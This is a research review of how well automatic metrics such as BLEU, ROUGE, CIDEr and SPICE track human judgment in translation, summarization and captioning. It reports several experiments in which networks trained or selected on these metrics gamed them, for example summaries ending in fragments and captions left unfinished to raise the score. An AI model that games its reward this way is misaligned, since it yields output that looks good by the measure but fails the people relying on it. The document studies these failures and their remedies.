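The 2025 round of WMT was harder than earlier ones. Its translation task covered 30 language pairs (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*). *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) tested metrics on 16 of them, including English into Bhojpuri and Maasai, with about 20 translation systems per pair. An automatic estimator chose source texts that would be difficult to translate. Human annotators marked errors and then scored each translation from 0 to 100 for 14 of the pairs, and used MQM for the other two.

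For whole systems, the organizers used *soft pairwise accuracy*, which takes into account how certain each ranking is. A significance test gives a $p$-value for each pair of systems, once from the human ratings ($p_h$) and once from the metric ($p_m$), and the pair scores $1-|p_h-p_m|$. If the human ratings give 0.40 and the metric gives 0.01, the pair scores 0.61, because the metric's ranking was more certain than the human ratings justified. Large language models used as raters scored highest on this measure.

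The ranking was very different for single segments. YiSi-1, BERTScore and chrF took the top three places, ahead of both the language models and the learned metrics that had led in recent years. YiSi-1 and BERTScore compare neural word representations, while chrF is a hand-written metric that counts runs of characters instead of words. Lavie and colleagues call the result surprising and say it needs further analysis. One possible explanation is that learned metrics generalize poorly from the older contests they were trained on. COMET-22, for example, learned mainly from WMT ratings of 2017 to 2019. But the languages, the difficulty of the texts and the rating method all changed at once, so the results can't isolate the cause.

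The task also included *challenge sets*, which research teams write to expose a metric's weaknesses. These showed that current metrics can give good scores to fluent text unrelated to the source and have systematic gender biases. Such failures hardly affect a metric's correlation with human judgment if the systems in the contest seldom produce that kind of output.

### The outputs a correlation covers

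If a metric orders 85% of system pairs correctly in one contest, it should do about as well on new systems of the same kind, with similar texts and raters. But this is only an estimate. BLEU's correlation with human judgment swings from one WMT contest to the next.

A metric's correlation with human ratings on one sample of outputs supports no claim about other kinds of output. For any metric $m$ and any sample of rated outputs, we can define a second metric $m'$ that equals $m$ on every output in the sample and gives arbitrary scores to everything else. Both have the same correlation with the human ratings, so the validation study gives no reason to prefer either. Relying on $m$ elsewhere requires assuming that the new outputs resemble the old ones in the ways that affect the score. That assumption is reasonable for a slightly improved version of a system in the sample, but much less reasonable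 for an optimizer, which may find outputs that no system in the sample would have produced.

Whether an optimizer finds such outputs depends on how much it can adjust. Most of the six similar systems in the 2005 NIST evaluation had used Och's method to tune their weights for BLEU, and BLEU still predicted their adequacy ratings well, with a squared correlation of 0.87. But that method adjusts only a few weights. Callison-Burch and colleagues criticized BLEU but still considered it acceptable for this kind of tuning until someone proposed a better metric.

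## BLEU as the training objective in machine translation

In 2016, Google trained a strong translation system on a BLEU-like reward. BLEU rose by 0.81 points, but human ratings did not rise. In the same year, Shen and colleagues raised BLEU by 5 to 7 points on Chinese–English, and both of their evaluators preferred the new translations. The size of the gains may alone explain the different outcomes, but neither experiment can show whether it does. Before 2016, researchers had tuned older systems to BLEU and to rival metrics, then asked people to compare the translations.

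### Tuning phrase-based systems to rival metrics

Phrase-based systems, the standard before neural networks, build translations from stored translations of short word sequences. Their developers used Och's line search to set about a dozen weights, almost always to maximize BLEU. By 2010, several newer metrics had correlated better with human judgment than BLEU, which suggested that tuning to them might produce better translations.

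Cer, Manning and Jurafsky (2010), in *The Best Lexical Metric for Phrase-Based Statistical MT System Optimization*, tuned one phrase-based system to many metrics, including BLEU, TER and METEOR. METEOR matches words in the output with words in the reference, accepting synonyms and shared word stems, and penalizes matches that are scattered or out of order. The table shows some of the Chinese–English results.

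| Tuned to | BLEU | TER (lower is better) | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 31.8 | 76.8 | 43.3 |
| TER | 28.8 | 71.3 | 38.7 |
| METEOR | 30.0 | 84.7 | 44.7 |

Each version of the system did best on the metric it was tuned on and lost several points on the others. The system had only 14 adjustable weights, so even slight control over the output was enough to make the metrics disagree. At most one of the three metrics could have tracked quality closely.

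To find out which, Cer and colleagues paid crowd workers to compare pairs of translations of 200 sentences per language, with a human reference shown alongside. Three workers judged each pair. For Chinese–English, they preferred the BLEU-tuned system to one tuned to TERp, an extension of TER with synonyms and paraphrases, on 57.5% of sentences ($p = 0.02$). For Arabic–English, they preferred the BLEU-tuned system to one tuned to a version of METEOR on 62% ($p < 0.001$). Both TERp and METEOR had a better record of correlating with human judgment than BLEU, and the settings of that version of METEOR had even been fitted to human rankings.

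Cer and colleagues concluded that a metric that correlates better with human judgment is not necessarily a better tuning target. Their example is BLEU without its brevity penalty. A system tuned on it would probably produce absurdly short translations. A correlation study might not reveal this problem, because the penalty would hardly affect the ranking of systems whose translations are all of normal length.

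Their human comparisons are weaker evidence than the conclusion suggests. Of the 25 comparisons they report, three have a $p$-value below 0.05, and we would expect about one by chance. Only the Arabic–English result against METEOR would survive a standard correction for the number of tests. Tuning to TERp was also unstable, which further weakens the TERp result. Over five runs from different starting points, the BLEU scores of the TERp-tuned systems had a standard deviation of 2.5 points, compared with 0.3 for BLEU-tuned systems. The workers may therefore have judged the output of a bad run.

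### A metric that beat BLEU

A year later, Liu, Dahlmeier and Ng (2011) got the opposite result with their own metric, TESLA-M, in *Better Evaluation Metrics Lead to Better Machine Translation*. TESLA-M counts matching n-grams, as BLEU does, but it gives partial credit for synonyms and weights recall four times as heavily as precision. It also divides an n-gram's weight by ten for each function word in it, such as "the" or "of". In the 2010 WMT contest, TESLA-M's rankings of whole systems for translation into English correlated at 0.93 with human rankings, compared with 0.89 for BLEU.

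Liu and colleagues used BLEU, TER and two versions of TESLA to tune a hierarchical phrase-based system, which can also store phrases with gaps. Twelve judges, four for each language, ranked the four outputs for 200 sentences. The next table compares BLEU with TESLA-M as the tuning target. The remaining judgments are ties.

| Into English from | BLEU when tuned to BLEU | BLEU when tuned to TESLA-M | Judges preferred BLEU-tuned | Judges preferred TESLA-M-tuned |
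|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 52.4 | 50.1 | 29% | 52% |
| Spanish | 56.4 | 52.5 | 31% | 51% |
| German | 49.6 | 45.6 | 28% | 37% |

The judges preferred the TESLA-tuned system in all three languages, even though its BLEU score was 2 to 4 points lower. All three differences are significant at the 1% level. The German result is less reliable because the judges agreed with one another on only 40% of comparisons, compared with the 33% expected from random answers.

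The BLEU-tuned systems averaged 22.4 words per sentence and the TESLA-M-tuned ones 26.6, while the human translations averaged 22. Although the BLEU-tuned output was closer to the human length, Liu and colleagues found when they read it that it tended to drop small words and use short paraphrases, often at the expense of quality. For example, it described a state acting "without money" where the TESLA-tuned system produced "without this money".

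BLEU rewards precision, so a system can raise its score by leaving out a "the" or "this" that may not match the reference. In this case, the output was still long enough to avoid the brevity penalty. TESLA-M rewards covering the reference and gives function words little weight. Liu and colleagues suggest that this left the system's language model free to place function words where they sounded natural.

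### The WMT tuning tasks

The organizers of WMT turned the question into a shared task in 2011. They gave every team the same Urdu–English system and the same tuning data (Callison-Burch, Koehn and colleagues, *Findings of the 2011 Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation*). Six teams each returned weights tuned to their own metric, and the organizers added two versions tuned to BLEU, one with four references per sentence and one with a single reference. Raters then compared the systems' translations of 883 test sentences, making more than 1,300 comparisons for each system.

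The version tuned to BLEU with four references won or tied 79% of its comparisons, the highest share of the eight versions. The version tuned to TESLA-F, a more elaborate variant of TESLA-M, won or tied 68% and ranked seventh, but each version won 28% outright. When the two were compared directly, raters preferred the BLEU-tuned output 32% of the time and the TESLA-F-tuned output 19% of the time, and called the rest ties.

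Nearly half of the comparisons between two machine translations ended in a tie, compared with about a fifth in the contest's main task for European languages. Callison-Burch and colleagues note that the Urdu translations were poor, and that people may not be good at telling one bad translation from another. One entry, tuned to a metric called ROSE, did at least as well as its opponent only 5% of the time because its output was far too long and full of errors. The organizers suspected a programming mistake, though one would also expect such output from a system exploiting a flawed metric.

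The TESLA team had tuned with the same software for the European languages and won. *TESLA at WMT 2011* (Dahlmeier, Liu and Ng, 2011) attributes the mixed result partly to TESLA-F's training. Its developers had fitted its component weights to human rankings from the 2008 WMT contest, and those weights may have suited Urdu–English output less well. The paper also judges the Urdu task's reference translations to be lower in quality. Tuning with TESLA again produced longer sentences, averaging 22.5 words on held-out data, compared with 18.7 for BLEU and 19.8 for the references. The extra length had apparently helped with French and Spanish but brought no clear benefit with Urdu.

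Later rounds did not produce a clear winner either. Among tuned Czech–English systems, WMT (2015) placed two BLEU-tuned systems in the top group and the METEOR-tuned one in the group below. In WMT (2016), the highest-rated and lowest-rated of six Czech–English systems were both tuned to BLEU, but with different algorithms. The organizers warned that the human ratings supported very few clear distinctions, so even this contrast may be partly noise.

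The TESLA result for French and Spanish is the best evidence from this period that the choice of metric matters to readers. Most of the other comparisons were too close to call. They also all compare one tuning target with another, so they don't show whether optimizing BLEU makes translations better or worse than they were before. The neural experiments of 2016 tested this by having people rate the same network's translations before and after it trained on the metric.

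### Google's experiment

Wu and colleagues used four measures in turn to train and evaluate Google's translation system. They trained the network on likelihood, then on sentence-level GLEU, reported BLEU over the whole test set, and finally asked people to rate the translations.

Since GLEU takes the smaller of precision and recall, a system can't raise it by writing only a few safe words or by adding extra ones. The second stage of training maximized

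$$\mathcal{O}(\theta) = 0.017\sum_i \log P_\theta(Y^{*}_i \mid X_i) + \sum_i \mathbb{E}_{Y \sim P_\theta(\cdot \mid X_i)}\big[\mathrm{GLEU}(Y, Y^{*}_i)\big]$$

where $X_i$ is a source sentence and $Y^*_i$ its reference. As a baseline for the policy gradient, they subtracted the average reward of 15 sampled translations.

The likelihood term had a weight of only 0.017, but log-likelihoods are much larger in magnitude than GLEU scores. If the network gives each word of a 25-word reference a probability of 0.25, the log-probability of the sentence is about −35. Multiplied by 0.017, this is −0.59, which is comparable in size to a GLEU score between 0 and 1. The likelihood term therefore still limited how far the network could move toward high-scoring but improbable text.

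Wu and colleagues trained the English–French model on likelihood for about six days on 96 graphics processors, then on the reward for about three more, until BLEU on the development set stopped improving. The single-model scores below are averages over eight models, and an ensemble combines the predictions of all eight.

| | Before reward training | After |
|---|---|---|
| English–French, single model, BLEU | 38.95 | 39.92 |
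| English–German, single model, BLEU | 24.67 | 24.60 |
| English–French, ensemble, BLEU | 40.35 | 41.16 |
| English–German, ensemble, BLEU | 26.20 | 26.30 |
| English–French, ensemble, human rating (0–6) | 4.46 | 4.44 |

For English–German, single-model BLEU rose by about 0.4 points on the development set, but the gain disappeared on the test set. Reward training therefore failed to improve even the automatic metric on new sentences, regardless of how well that metric matches readers' judgments. The development score was also somewhat inflated because Wu and colleagues used it to decide when to stop training. The English–German training set had only 5 million sentence pairs, against 36 million for English–French, and they switched off dropout, a standard protection against overfitting, during reward training. Either could have contributed, but they did not test this.

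Even the English–French gain could be partly achieved without reward training. Beam search tends to favor short translations, and neural systems of the time sometimes skipped part of the source. Wu and colleagues corrected for both with two small adjustments to the search, one for length and one for coverage of the source sentence. Reward training raised BLEU on the development set from 30.3 to 32.0 without these adjustments, but only from 31.4 to 32.2 with them. Reward training had apparently taught the network to translate the whole sentence, which readers would probably appreciate, but the adjusted search already achieved much of this.

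The human evaluation covered 500 English–French examples. Raters fluent in both languages saw four translations of each source sentence side by side: one from a phrase-based system, one from each of the two ensembles and one by a human translator. A score of 6 meant a perfect translation, and 4 meant that the translation kept most of the meaning but might have grammar mistakes. The phrase-based system averaged 3.87 and the human translations 4.82. Reward training changed the ensemble's average from 4.46 to 4.44.

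Wu and colleagues offered three possible explanations: the sample of 500 was fairly small, the BLEU gain of 0.81 may have been too small for raters to notice, and BLEU may not match what people perceive as quality.

Because of this doubt, they left reward training out of their experiments on Google's production data, which were hundreds of times larger than the public data. On six language pairs, likelihood training alone closed between 58% and 87% of the gap in ratings between Google's existing phrase-based system and human translators.

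### What a difference of −0.02 can show

The reported ratings are averages without any measure of spread, so the margin of error has to be estimated. If the difference between a rater's scores for the two ensembles has a standard deviation of 1 point across sentences, the standard error over 500 sentences is $1/\sqrt{500}$, or about 0.045. The 95% confidence interval then runs from −0.11 to +0.07. Under that assumption, the experiment rules out an improvement of 0.2 points but not one of 0.05. Reliably detecting a difference of 0.05 would take about 3,000 sentences.

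In the same evaluation, the likelihood-trained ensemble beat the phrase-based system by 3.35 BLEU and 0.59 rating points, or 0.18 rating points per BLEU point. At that rate, a gain of 0.81 BLEU should have raised the rating by roughly 0.14, which is outside the interval. This suggests that each BLEU point gained from reward training improved readers' ratings less than each point gained from the switch to neural networks.

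But this estimate of how much quality a BLEU point represents may be too high. BLEU is poor at comparing different kinds of system, and it may have understated how much better the neural translations were. Between two versions of the same network, 0.81 BLEU could correspond to a much smaller difference in quality than this estimate implies. Mathur and colleagues also found BLEU differences unreliable below 3 points, and 0.81 is well below that.

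The result is good evidence that this use of reward training didn't bring a large improvement. The drop of 0.02 is well within the noise, so it isn't evidence that training on BLEU made the translations worse. The result also doesn't show that BLEU was no longer related to human judgment, because a relationship too weak to detect in 500 examples would have produced the same numbers.

### The gains from minimum-risk training

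Shen and colleagues also had people evaluate their system, but only for Chinese–English. Two evaluators compared translations of 100 randomly chosen test sentences without knowing which system had produced each translation.

| | Minimum-risk training better | Equal | Likelihood training better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator 1 | 54% | 24% | 22% |
| Evaluator 2 | 53% | 22% | 25% |

The test is small, but the preference is clear. A sign test for each evaluator, excluding sentences where they had no preference, gives $p$-values of about 0.0004 and 0.002. Both evaluators judged the same 100 sentences, so their agreement shows that the preference was not one person's taste, but it doesn't double the sample size.

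The system that Shen and colleagues trained on sentence-level BLEU also improved on TER, which it was not trained on. On most test sets, its output needed 6 to 8 fewer edits per 100 reference words. TER uses the same references and also rewards matching words, so it isn't an independent check on meaning. Still, a gain on a second metric was not guaranteed, since tuning to one metric had often made another worse in Cer and colleagues' phrase-based experiments.

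One of their published examples shows the kind of error that training on BLEU could fix. The source describes a delegation with two Senate foreign policy assistants. The likelihood-trained network produced "a chinese foreign office assistant policy assistant", while the BLEU-trained network produced "two senate foreign policy assistants". Matching more of the reference's phrases brings an output like the first closer to the correct meaning. It improves a translation much less when the translation is already accurate and differs from the reference only in style.

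### Does the size of the gain explain the difference?

Shen and colleagues' system gained an average of 6.4 BLEU points over five test sets, about eight times the 0.81 gained by Google's ensemble. Their evaluators preferred the new system to the old one by about 30 percentage points. If this margin is proportional to the BLEU gain, a gain of 0.81 would give a margin of about 4 points, such as 40% against 36% with the rest ties. The standard error of such a margin over the 500 sentences in Google's test is also about 4 points. The test would usually have missed a preference this small, and would have needed around 4,000 sentences for an 80% chance of detecting it.

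By this calculation, size alone could explain why one team saw an improvement and the other didn't. But the calculation is rough, because BLEU points weren't comparable between the two experiments. Shen and colleagues' Chinese–English data had four references per sentence, while the English–French data had one. More references allow more possible matches, so the same improvement in a translation can raise the score by a different amount.

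They gave this as one reason why their gains were much smaller for the other languages, at 1.4 BLEU for English–French and 1.6 for English–German. The other reason was that Chinese differs more from English in structure, which leaves more for sentence-level training to correct. Their English–French gain was close to Google's single-model gain of 0.97, but they reported no human comparison for French or German, which would have been the most useful for judging Google's result.

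The starting points were also very different. On the same English–French test set, Shen and colleagues' likelihood-trained network scored 29.9 BLEU and Google's scored 38.95. On Chinese–English, Shen and colleagues' likelihood-trained network was behind a phrase-based system on one of the five test sets. A weak system makes many gross errors that both BLEU and readers penalize, so training on BLEU can improve both the score and the translations. A stronger system makes fewer such errors, and a larger share of its differences from the reference are legitimate choices of wording, so further BLEU gains may come increasingly from imitating the reference's style.

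This would make a BLEU point worth less as a system improves. Alternatively, the value of a BLEU point could be constant, and Google's test could have been too small to detect it. Both explanations fit the two results. To tell them apart, a team would have to save versions of one system throughout training on BLEU and have people rate enough sentences from each. Shen and colleagues and Wu and colleagues compared only the system before training on the metric with the system after it.

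## ROUGE and CIDEr as rewards in summarization and image captioning

Raters noticed no change after Google trained its translation system on a BLEU-like reward. In summarization, by contrast, training on ROUGE alone raised the score by about three points but made the summaries much harder to read. In image captioning, training on CIDEr raised scores by ten points or more but left nearly half of one system's captions without a proper ending. In another captioning experiment, however, raters preferred captions from reward-trained networks to those from a likelihood-trained one.

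### Training a summarizer on ROUGE

Paulus and colleagues trained their network on CNN/Daily Mail, a set of about 287,000 news articles with the bullet-point highlights that the news sites published alongside them. The highlights serve as references and average 53 words. After likelihood training, they trained two networks further from the best weights, one using the self-critical method with ROUGE-L as its only reward, and the other using a mix of that reward and likelihood.

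Crowd workers then judged summaries of 100 test articles. They saw the article, the reference and the networks' summaries side by side, without knowing the source of each summary. Five workers scored each summary from 1 to 10 for readability (how well written it is) and for relevance (how well it captures the important parts of the article).

| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
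|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 38.30 | 14.81 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward only | 41.16 | 15.75 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Reward and likelihood | 39.87 | 15.82 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The ratings have no reported margin of error. If the difference between two networks' ratings has a standard deviation of 2 points across articles, the standard error over 100 articles is 0.2. The fall of 2.58 in readability is then more than ten standard errors, far too large to be explained by chance. The mixed network's lead over likelihood training, 0.28 for readability and 0.31 for relevance, is about 1.5 standard errors. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that training on ROUGE alone made the summaries worse, but weak evidence that mixed training improved on likelihood training.

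The paper's abstract is easy to misread because it attributes results from two different networks to one model. It reports a ROUGE-1 score of 41.16 for "our model" and adds that human evaluation shows the model's summaries to be of higher quality. The reward-only network achieved that score, but raters found its summaries the least readable. They preferred the summaries from the mixed network, which scored 39.87. The body of the paper distinguishes between the two networks and warns against optimizing ROUGE alone.

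The mixed objective gives the reward a weight of 0.9984 and likelihood a weight of 0.0016. The effective imbalance is smaller, because the self-critical method multiplies each sample's gradient by a difference between two scores. If a sampled summary scores 0.05 higher than the greedy one, its log-probability gets about 30 times the weight of the reference's. The reward steps also vary in direction between samples and partly cancel, while every likelihood step raises the probability of text that a person wrote.

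A model can produce readable text without losing many ROUGE points. On a second data set, from the New York Times, ROUGE-1 rose from 44.26 to 47.22 with training on the reward alone and to 47.03 with the mixed objective. However, Paulus and colleagues report no human ratings for those summaries.

### Why fragments raise the score

One test article is about the racing driver Jenson Button, who missed the start of the Bahrain Grand Prix. The reward-only network's summary opens with two good sentences, taken almost word for word from the article, and ends with "To lead 2,000 laps. . In. . . And. ." This summary has a ROUGE-1 score of 50.00. The likelihood-trained network's summary scores 41.58 and contains one fragment, "The Briton." The mixed network's summary scores 44.00 and contains no fragments.

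The F1 formula explains why such scraps pay. If a summary of $n$ words shares $M$ words with a reference of $m$ words, its score is $F = 2M/(m+n)$. Suppose the network adds $k$ more words, of which $j$ match. The score rises if

$$\frac{2(M+j)}{m+n+k} > \frac{2M}{m+n}, \qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad \frac{j}{k} > \frac{F}{2}$$

At a score of 0.40, adding words raises the score if more than one in five of them match the reference. The same is true of ROUGE-L, except that the new matches must also come in the right order.

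A full sentence usually needs some words that aren't in the reference, but a fragment can consist only of words likely to match. The reference for the Button article contains "Lewis", "Hamilton" and "and", none of which the summary had used in its opening sentences, so the fragments "Lewis Hamilton has" and "And" add three matches in four words. The standard ROUGE program discards punctuation, so the stray periods don't lower the score.

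Paulus and colleagues also tried ROUGE-2 as the reward. The summaries then almost always ran to the maximum length, often stopping in the middle of a sentence. Under every version of ROUGE, added text raises the score if it matches the reference more than about half as well as the text already there. With ROUGE-2 at about 0.16, only about 8% of the added word pairs have to match. This encourages long summaries, but since it also applies to ROUGE-L, it doesn't explain why the problem was worse with ROUGE-2.

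### Question answering as a reward

Scialom, Lamprier and colleagues (2019), in *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models*, started from a stronger network and got a larger drop in readability. They also tested rewards that combine ROUGE-L with two scores based on question answering. Three English speakers rated summaries of 50 articles from the CNN/Daily Mail test set.

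| Reward | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (likelihood only) | 42.24 | 17.78 | 37.44 | 7.07 | 5.82 |
| ROUGE-L | 45.62 | 16.30 | 41.60 | 2.14 | 5.48 |
| ROUGE-L and questions, equal weights | 43.36 | 18.06 | 38.33 | 5.94 | 6.34 |
| ROUGE-L and questions, fitted weights | 42.71 | 17.81 | 37.94 | 6.96 | 6.21 |
| Human reference | – | – | – | 7.27 | 7.40 |

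The summaries from ROUGE-L training often began well and then turned into meaningless text. This is consistent with ROUGE-2 falling by 1.5 points while the other two scores rose, because fragments can contain matching words in the right order without matching many adjacent pairs. Someone checking ROUGE-2 would have noticed a problem here, but not in the work of Paulus and colleagues, where ROUGE-2 rose by almost a point.

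Scialom and colleagues say that all their reward-trained networks used a mix of reward and likelihood, so adding likelihood does not guarantee readable output.

To compute the question-answering scores, a program blanks out a name in a sentence from the article, which turns the sentence into a question. A separate network then tries to fill in the blank after reading only the summary. One score measures how many words its answer shares with the missing name, and the other is the probability it gives the right answer. Neither score needs a reference summary. Scialom and colleagues argue that these scores depend partly on readability, since the answering network learned from ordinary prose and has to find the answer in the summary.

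They checked this against the ratings that Paulus and colleagues had collected. The probability score correlated with readability at 0.33 and with relevance at 0.31, compared with 0.13 and 0.18 for ROUGE-L. Böhm and colleagues had found a higher correlation for ROUGE-L, 0.27. Their sample included summaries from Paulus and colleagues' likelihood-trained and mixed networks but not from the reward-only network, which produced a third of the summaries in the Paulus sample. ROUGE-L's correlation may therefore have been lower in the Paulus sample because it included a network trained only on ROUGE. The two groups of raters also answered different questions, so the comparison is only suggestive.

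For the fitted reward, Scialom and colleagues chose the weights that best predicted the earlier ratings: 0.86 for ROUGE-L, 2.27 for the probability score and 0.64 for word overlap. Under these weights, the network trained with equal weights and the one trained with fitted weights both score 136.4, but raters gave the first 5.94 for readability and the second 6.96. The metric missed this difference even though it was fitted to human ratings. Scialom and colleagues attribute the first network's lower readability to the larger relative weight of ROUGE-L in its reward.

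Both combined rewards raised relevance significantly. Because the question-answering scores need no references, Scialom and colleagues could also train on articles without them, including the test articles. This raised relevance to 6.80, with readability at 6.89. These scores aren't comparable with those of networks that never trained on the test articles, though a news site could train the same way on the articles it wants to summarize.

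### Keeping the reward away from the wording

In *Fast Abstractive Summarization with Reinforce-Selected Sentence Rewriting*, Chen and Bansal (2018) limited what the reward could change. One network selects sentences from the article, and another shortens and rephrases each of them. They first trained both networks on likelihood, then scored each rewritten sentence with ROUGE-L and used the score to train only the selector. The rewriting network stayed fixed, so the selector could raise the score by choosing better sentences but not by breaking them up.

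The system set a new record on ROUGE, and Chen and Bansal found it as fluent as a conventional network in their human evaluation. They had also tried training the rewriter on the reward, but this did not improve ROUGE for the whole summary. They suspect this training made the rewritten sentences repeat one another, because the reward scored each sentence separately.

### Selecting by ROUGE without training

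Selecting summaries by ROUGE can also make them worse, even when no model is trained on it. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) sampled up to 2,048 summaries of each Reddit post from a likelihood-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters and kept the one with the highest ROUGE score. They repeated the selection using scores from three reward models, which are networks trained to predict which of two summaries a person will prefer.

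When summaries were selected by ROUGE, people's preference for them peaked at fewer samples, and at a much lower rate, than when they were selected by any of the reward models. Drawing more samples always raises the selected summary's ROUGE score, but past the peak it no longer improved the summaries. Quality also appears to have declined much faster under ROUGE than under the reward models.

This experiment rules out noisy training as an explanation for the damage in the earlier ones. Reinforcement learning can degrade a network for reasons unrelated to its reward, but here the weights never changed, and the likelihood-trained model wrote every candidate summary. The optimization pressure was also fairly mild. Stiennon and colleagues measure it by the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model, which for best-of-n selection is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or 6.6 nats for 2,048 samples. Their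 final reinforcement-learning runs, which used reward models, ended 14 and 18 nats from the original model.

ROUGE also became less informative as the summaries improved. When labelers compared two summaries from likelihood-trained models, they preferred the one with the higher ROUGE score about 57% of the time. For pairs from a model trained on human feedback and never on ROUGE, the figure was about 50%, which is no better than chance.

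The reference summaries are part of the problem. Labelers gave the CNN/Daily Mail highlights, which serve as the references, an average of 5.54 out of 7 for overall quality, while they gave the first three sentences of the article 6.23. Those three sentences are about 50% longer, but they still score higher, at 5.68, after correcting for length. Stiennon and colleagues examined 20 cases where labelers strongly preferred the article's opening. In 13 of them the highlights left out a key point, often because the writer assumed people had read the headline. In 10 the highlights contained information that wasn't in the article. A summary can therefore get a high ROUGE score by resembling a text that readers consider worse than the article's opening. In the comparison by Paulus and colleagues, that opening had a ROUGE-1 score of 39.2, two points below the reward-only network.

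### CIDEr and unfinished captions

With self-critical training, Rennie and colleagues raised the best CIDEr score on the official COCO captioning server from 104.9 to 114.7. To prevent captions from ending in phrases such as "with a", they counted the end-of-sentence marker as a word when scoring captions, but not everyone who adopted the method did so.

*Improving Reinforcement Learning Based Image Captioning with Natural Language Prior* (Guo, Chang and colleagues, 2018) reports that 46% of the captions from a self-critical network were unfinished, ending in phrases such as "with a", "on a" or "of a". One of them, "a tall building with a clock tower with a", had a CIDEr score of 160.1, far above the average. The researchers then removed these endings and scored the captions again.

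| | Likelihood | CIDEr reward | CIDEr reward, endings removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple network: CIDEr | 89.8 | 101.8 | 96.1 |
| Simple network: METEOR | 24.2 | 24.6 | 23.9 |
| Network with attention: CIDEr | 95.1 | 105.7 | 100.8 |
| Network with attention: METEOR | 24.8 | 25.2 | 24.1 |

Almost half of the gain in CIDEr came from meaningless words. The networks scored slightly lower on METEOR than they had before reward training.

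The endings raise the reward because they lengthen the caption with words that barely lower its score. Captioning researchers normally use CIDEr-D, a variant that multiplies the score against each reference by $e^{-d^2/72}$, where $d$ is the difference in length. A caption two words too short loses 5%, and one four words too short loses 20%. The network can avoid this loss by adding words, and common ones are the safest because CIDEr gives little weight to phrases that occur in many captions. *A Thorough Review on Recent Deep Learning Methodologies for Image Captioning* (2021) gives the same explanation for captions such as "a little girl holding a cat in a of a".

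However, the length penalty can't be the only cause. Removing the endings lowered the simple network's average score by 5.6% but changed fewer than half of the captions, so the affected captions must have lost around 12% each. That is more than the penalty for being two words short. The rest of the drop presumably came from lost matches, since many references contain "with a".

Other networks trained on CIDEr had similar problems. *Consensus-based Sequence Training for Video Captioning* (2017) reports incomplete video captions such as "a woman is talking to a", which largely disappeared once the references included the end marker. Dos Santos, Colombini and Avila (2021), in *CIDEr-R*, trained on data with longer descriptions and found that networks repeated words to match the references' length. They revised the metric to tolerate differences in length, and training on the new version produced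 more descriptive captions.

Guo and colleagues instead restricted the network during training to three- or four-word sequences that occurred at least five times in human captions. This left an average of 56 possible words at each step, down from more than 9,000, and no caption ended badly. Volunteers compared captions from the restricted and unrestricted networks on 200 images. They preferred the restricted network's caption 400 times and the unrestricted network's 251 times, with 349 ties, even though the restricted network had a lower CIDEr score (102.0 against 105.7).

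Complete captions may not have to score lower. When Guo and colleagues used a small neural language model to decide which words to allow, the captions had a CIDEr score of 105.9, again without bad endings. On the official test server, though, this restricted network scored 104.3, while the unrestricted network scored 109.3 with 73% of its captions ending badly.

The problem also makes published scores hard to compare. Hu, Cavicchioli and Capotondi (2023), in *A request for clarity over the End of Sequence token*, found that leaving out the end marker can raise CIDEr-D scores by up to 4.1 points through trivial fragments, more than the 3.0 points Luo gained from a better baseline with a Transformer. A team that counts the marker gets proper sentences but may rank below one that doesn't.

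### A metric that ranked captions well but was a poor reward

SPICE, a captioning metric from 2016, compares the content of captions rather than their wording. A program parses each caption into a graph of objects, their attributes and the relations between them, and SPICE measures how well the candidate's graph matches that of the references. It correlated more strongly with human ratings than any earlier captioning metric. It also ranked human captions above those of automatic systems. The older metrics had ranked the winners of a 2015 contest above people, although people still wrote much better captions.

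In *Improved Image Captioning via Policy Gradient optimization of SPIDEr*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2016) trained a network with SPICE alone as the reward, and it wrote long, repetitive captions. Its caption for a photograph of a fire truck included "with a bus on the street with a bus on the street". Bad grammar has little effect on a SPICE score as long as the parser can extract objects and relations.

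Liu and colleagues conclude that a metric must give high scores to captions that people consider good, and only to those. SPICE meets the first condition but not the second. A correlation study can easily miss this failure because ordinary systems produce few captions that score well but read badly.

Liu and colleagues therefore added SPICE and CIDEr together with equal weights and called the result SPIDEr. They included CIDEr, which matches runs of words, to keep the captions fluent. For comparison, they trained the same network on a weighted sum of BLEU, CIDEr, METEOR and ROUGE. Three raters judged each caption for 492 test images as bad, okay, good or excellent, and the researchers counted the share rated okay or better.

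Likelihood training reached 38%, while captions written by people reached 87% on a separate set of images. Both reward-trained networks did significantly better than the likelihood-trained one ($p = 0.003$ for the network trained on the sum of older metrics and $p < 0.001$ for the one trained on SPIDEr). The SPIDEr network beat the other reward-trained network by 4 percentage points ($p = 0.014$), although it scored lower on all the older metrics, including CIDEr (100.0 against 101.3).

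Unlike the summarizers, these networks improved without any likelihood term in the second stage of training. Most captions from the likelihood-trained networks were bad, so there was much room for improvement, as in the Chinese–English translation experiment by Shen and colleagues. Captions are also short, and a weakness of one metric is harder to exploit when others contribute to the reward. The rating scale may have helped too, because its four grades are defined by whether the caption describes the image correctly and specifically, so a clumsy but correct caption could still get a good grade. However, the published examples from both networks are complete sentences, which suggests that lenient grading is not the main explanation.

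Vedantam and colleagues designed CIDEr to measure how closely a caption resembles what people write. While developing it, they noticed that the descriptions people rate as better often differ from the kind they write themselves. A caption that matches human captions perfectly may therefore not be the one readers prefer.

### Properties that the reward does not count

In each failure, the network scored higher by giving up something the metric did not count. Under ROUGE, it broke up sentences to fit in more matching words. Under CIDEr, it left captions unfinished to reach the right length, and under SPICE, it sacrificed grammar to mention more objects and relations. But a property can survive even when the metric ignores it. The ROUGE-trained summaries still opened with well-formed sentences, because text copied from the start of a news article matches the highlights well. Grammar broke down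 later in the summary, where fragments scored better than full sentences.

The successful remedies either restored the missing property to the training objective or prevented the reward from affecting it. A likelihood term penalizes unlikely word sequences, and an end marker lowers the score of unfinished captions. Chen and Bansal kept their rewriter fixed, so training on the reward could not degrade the wording of each sentence. But researchers designed these remedies after they had read the output and seen what was wrong.

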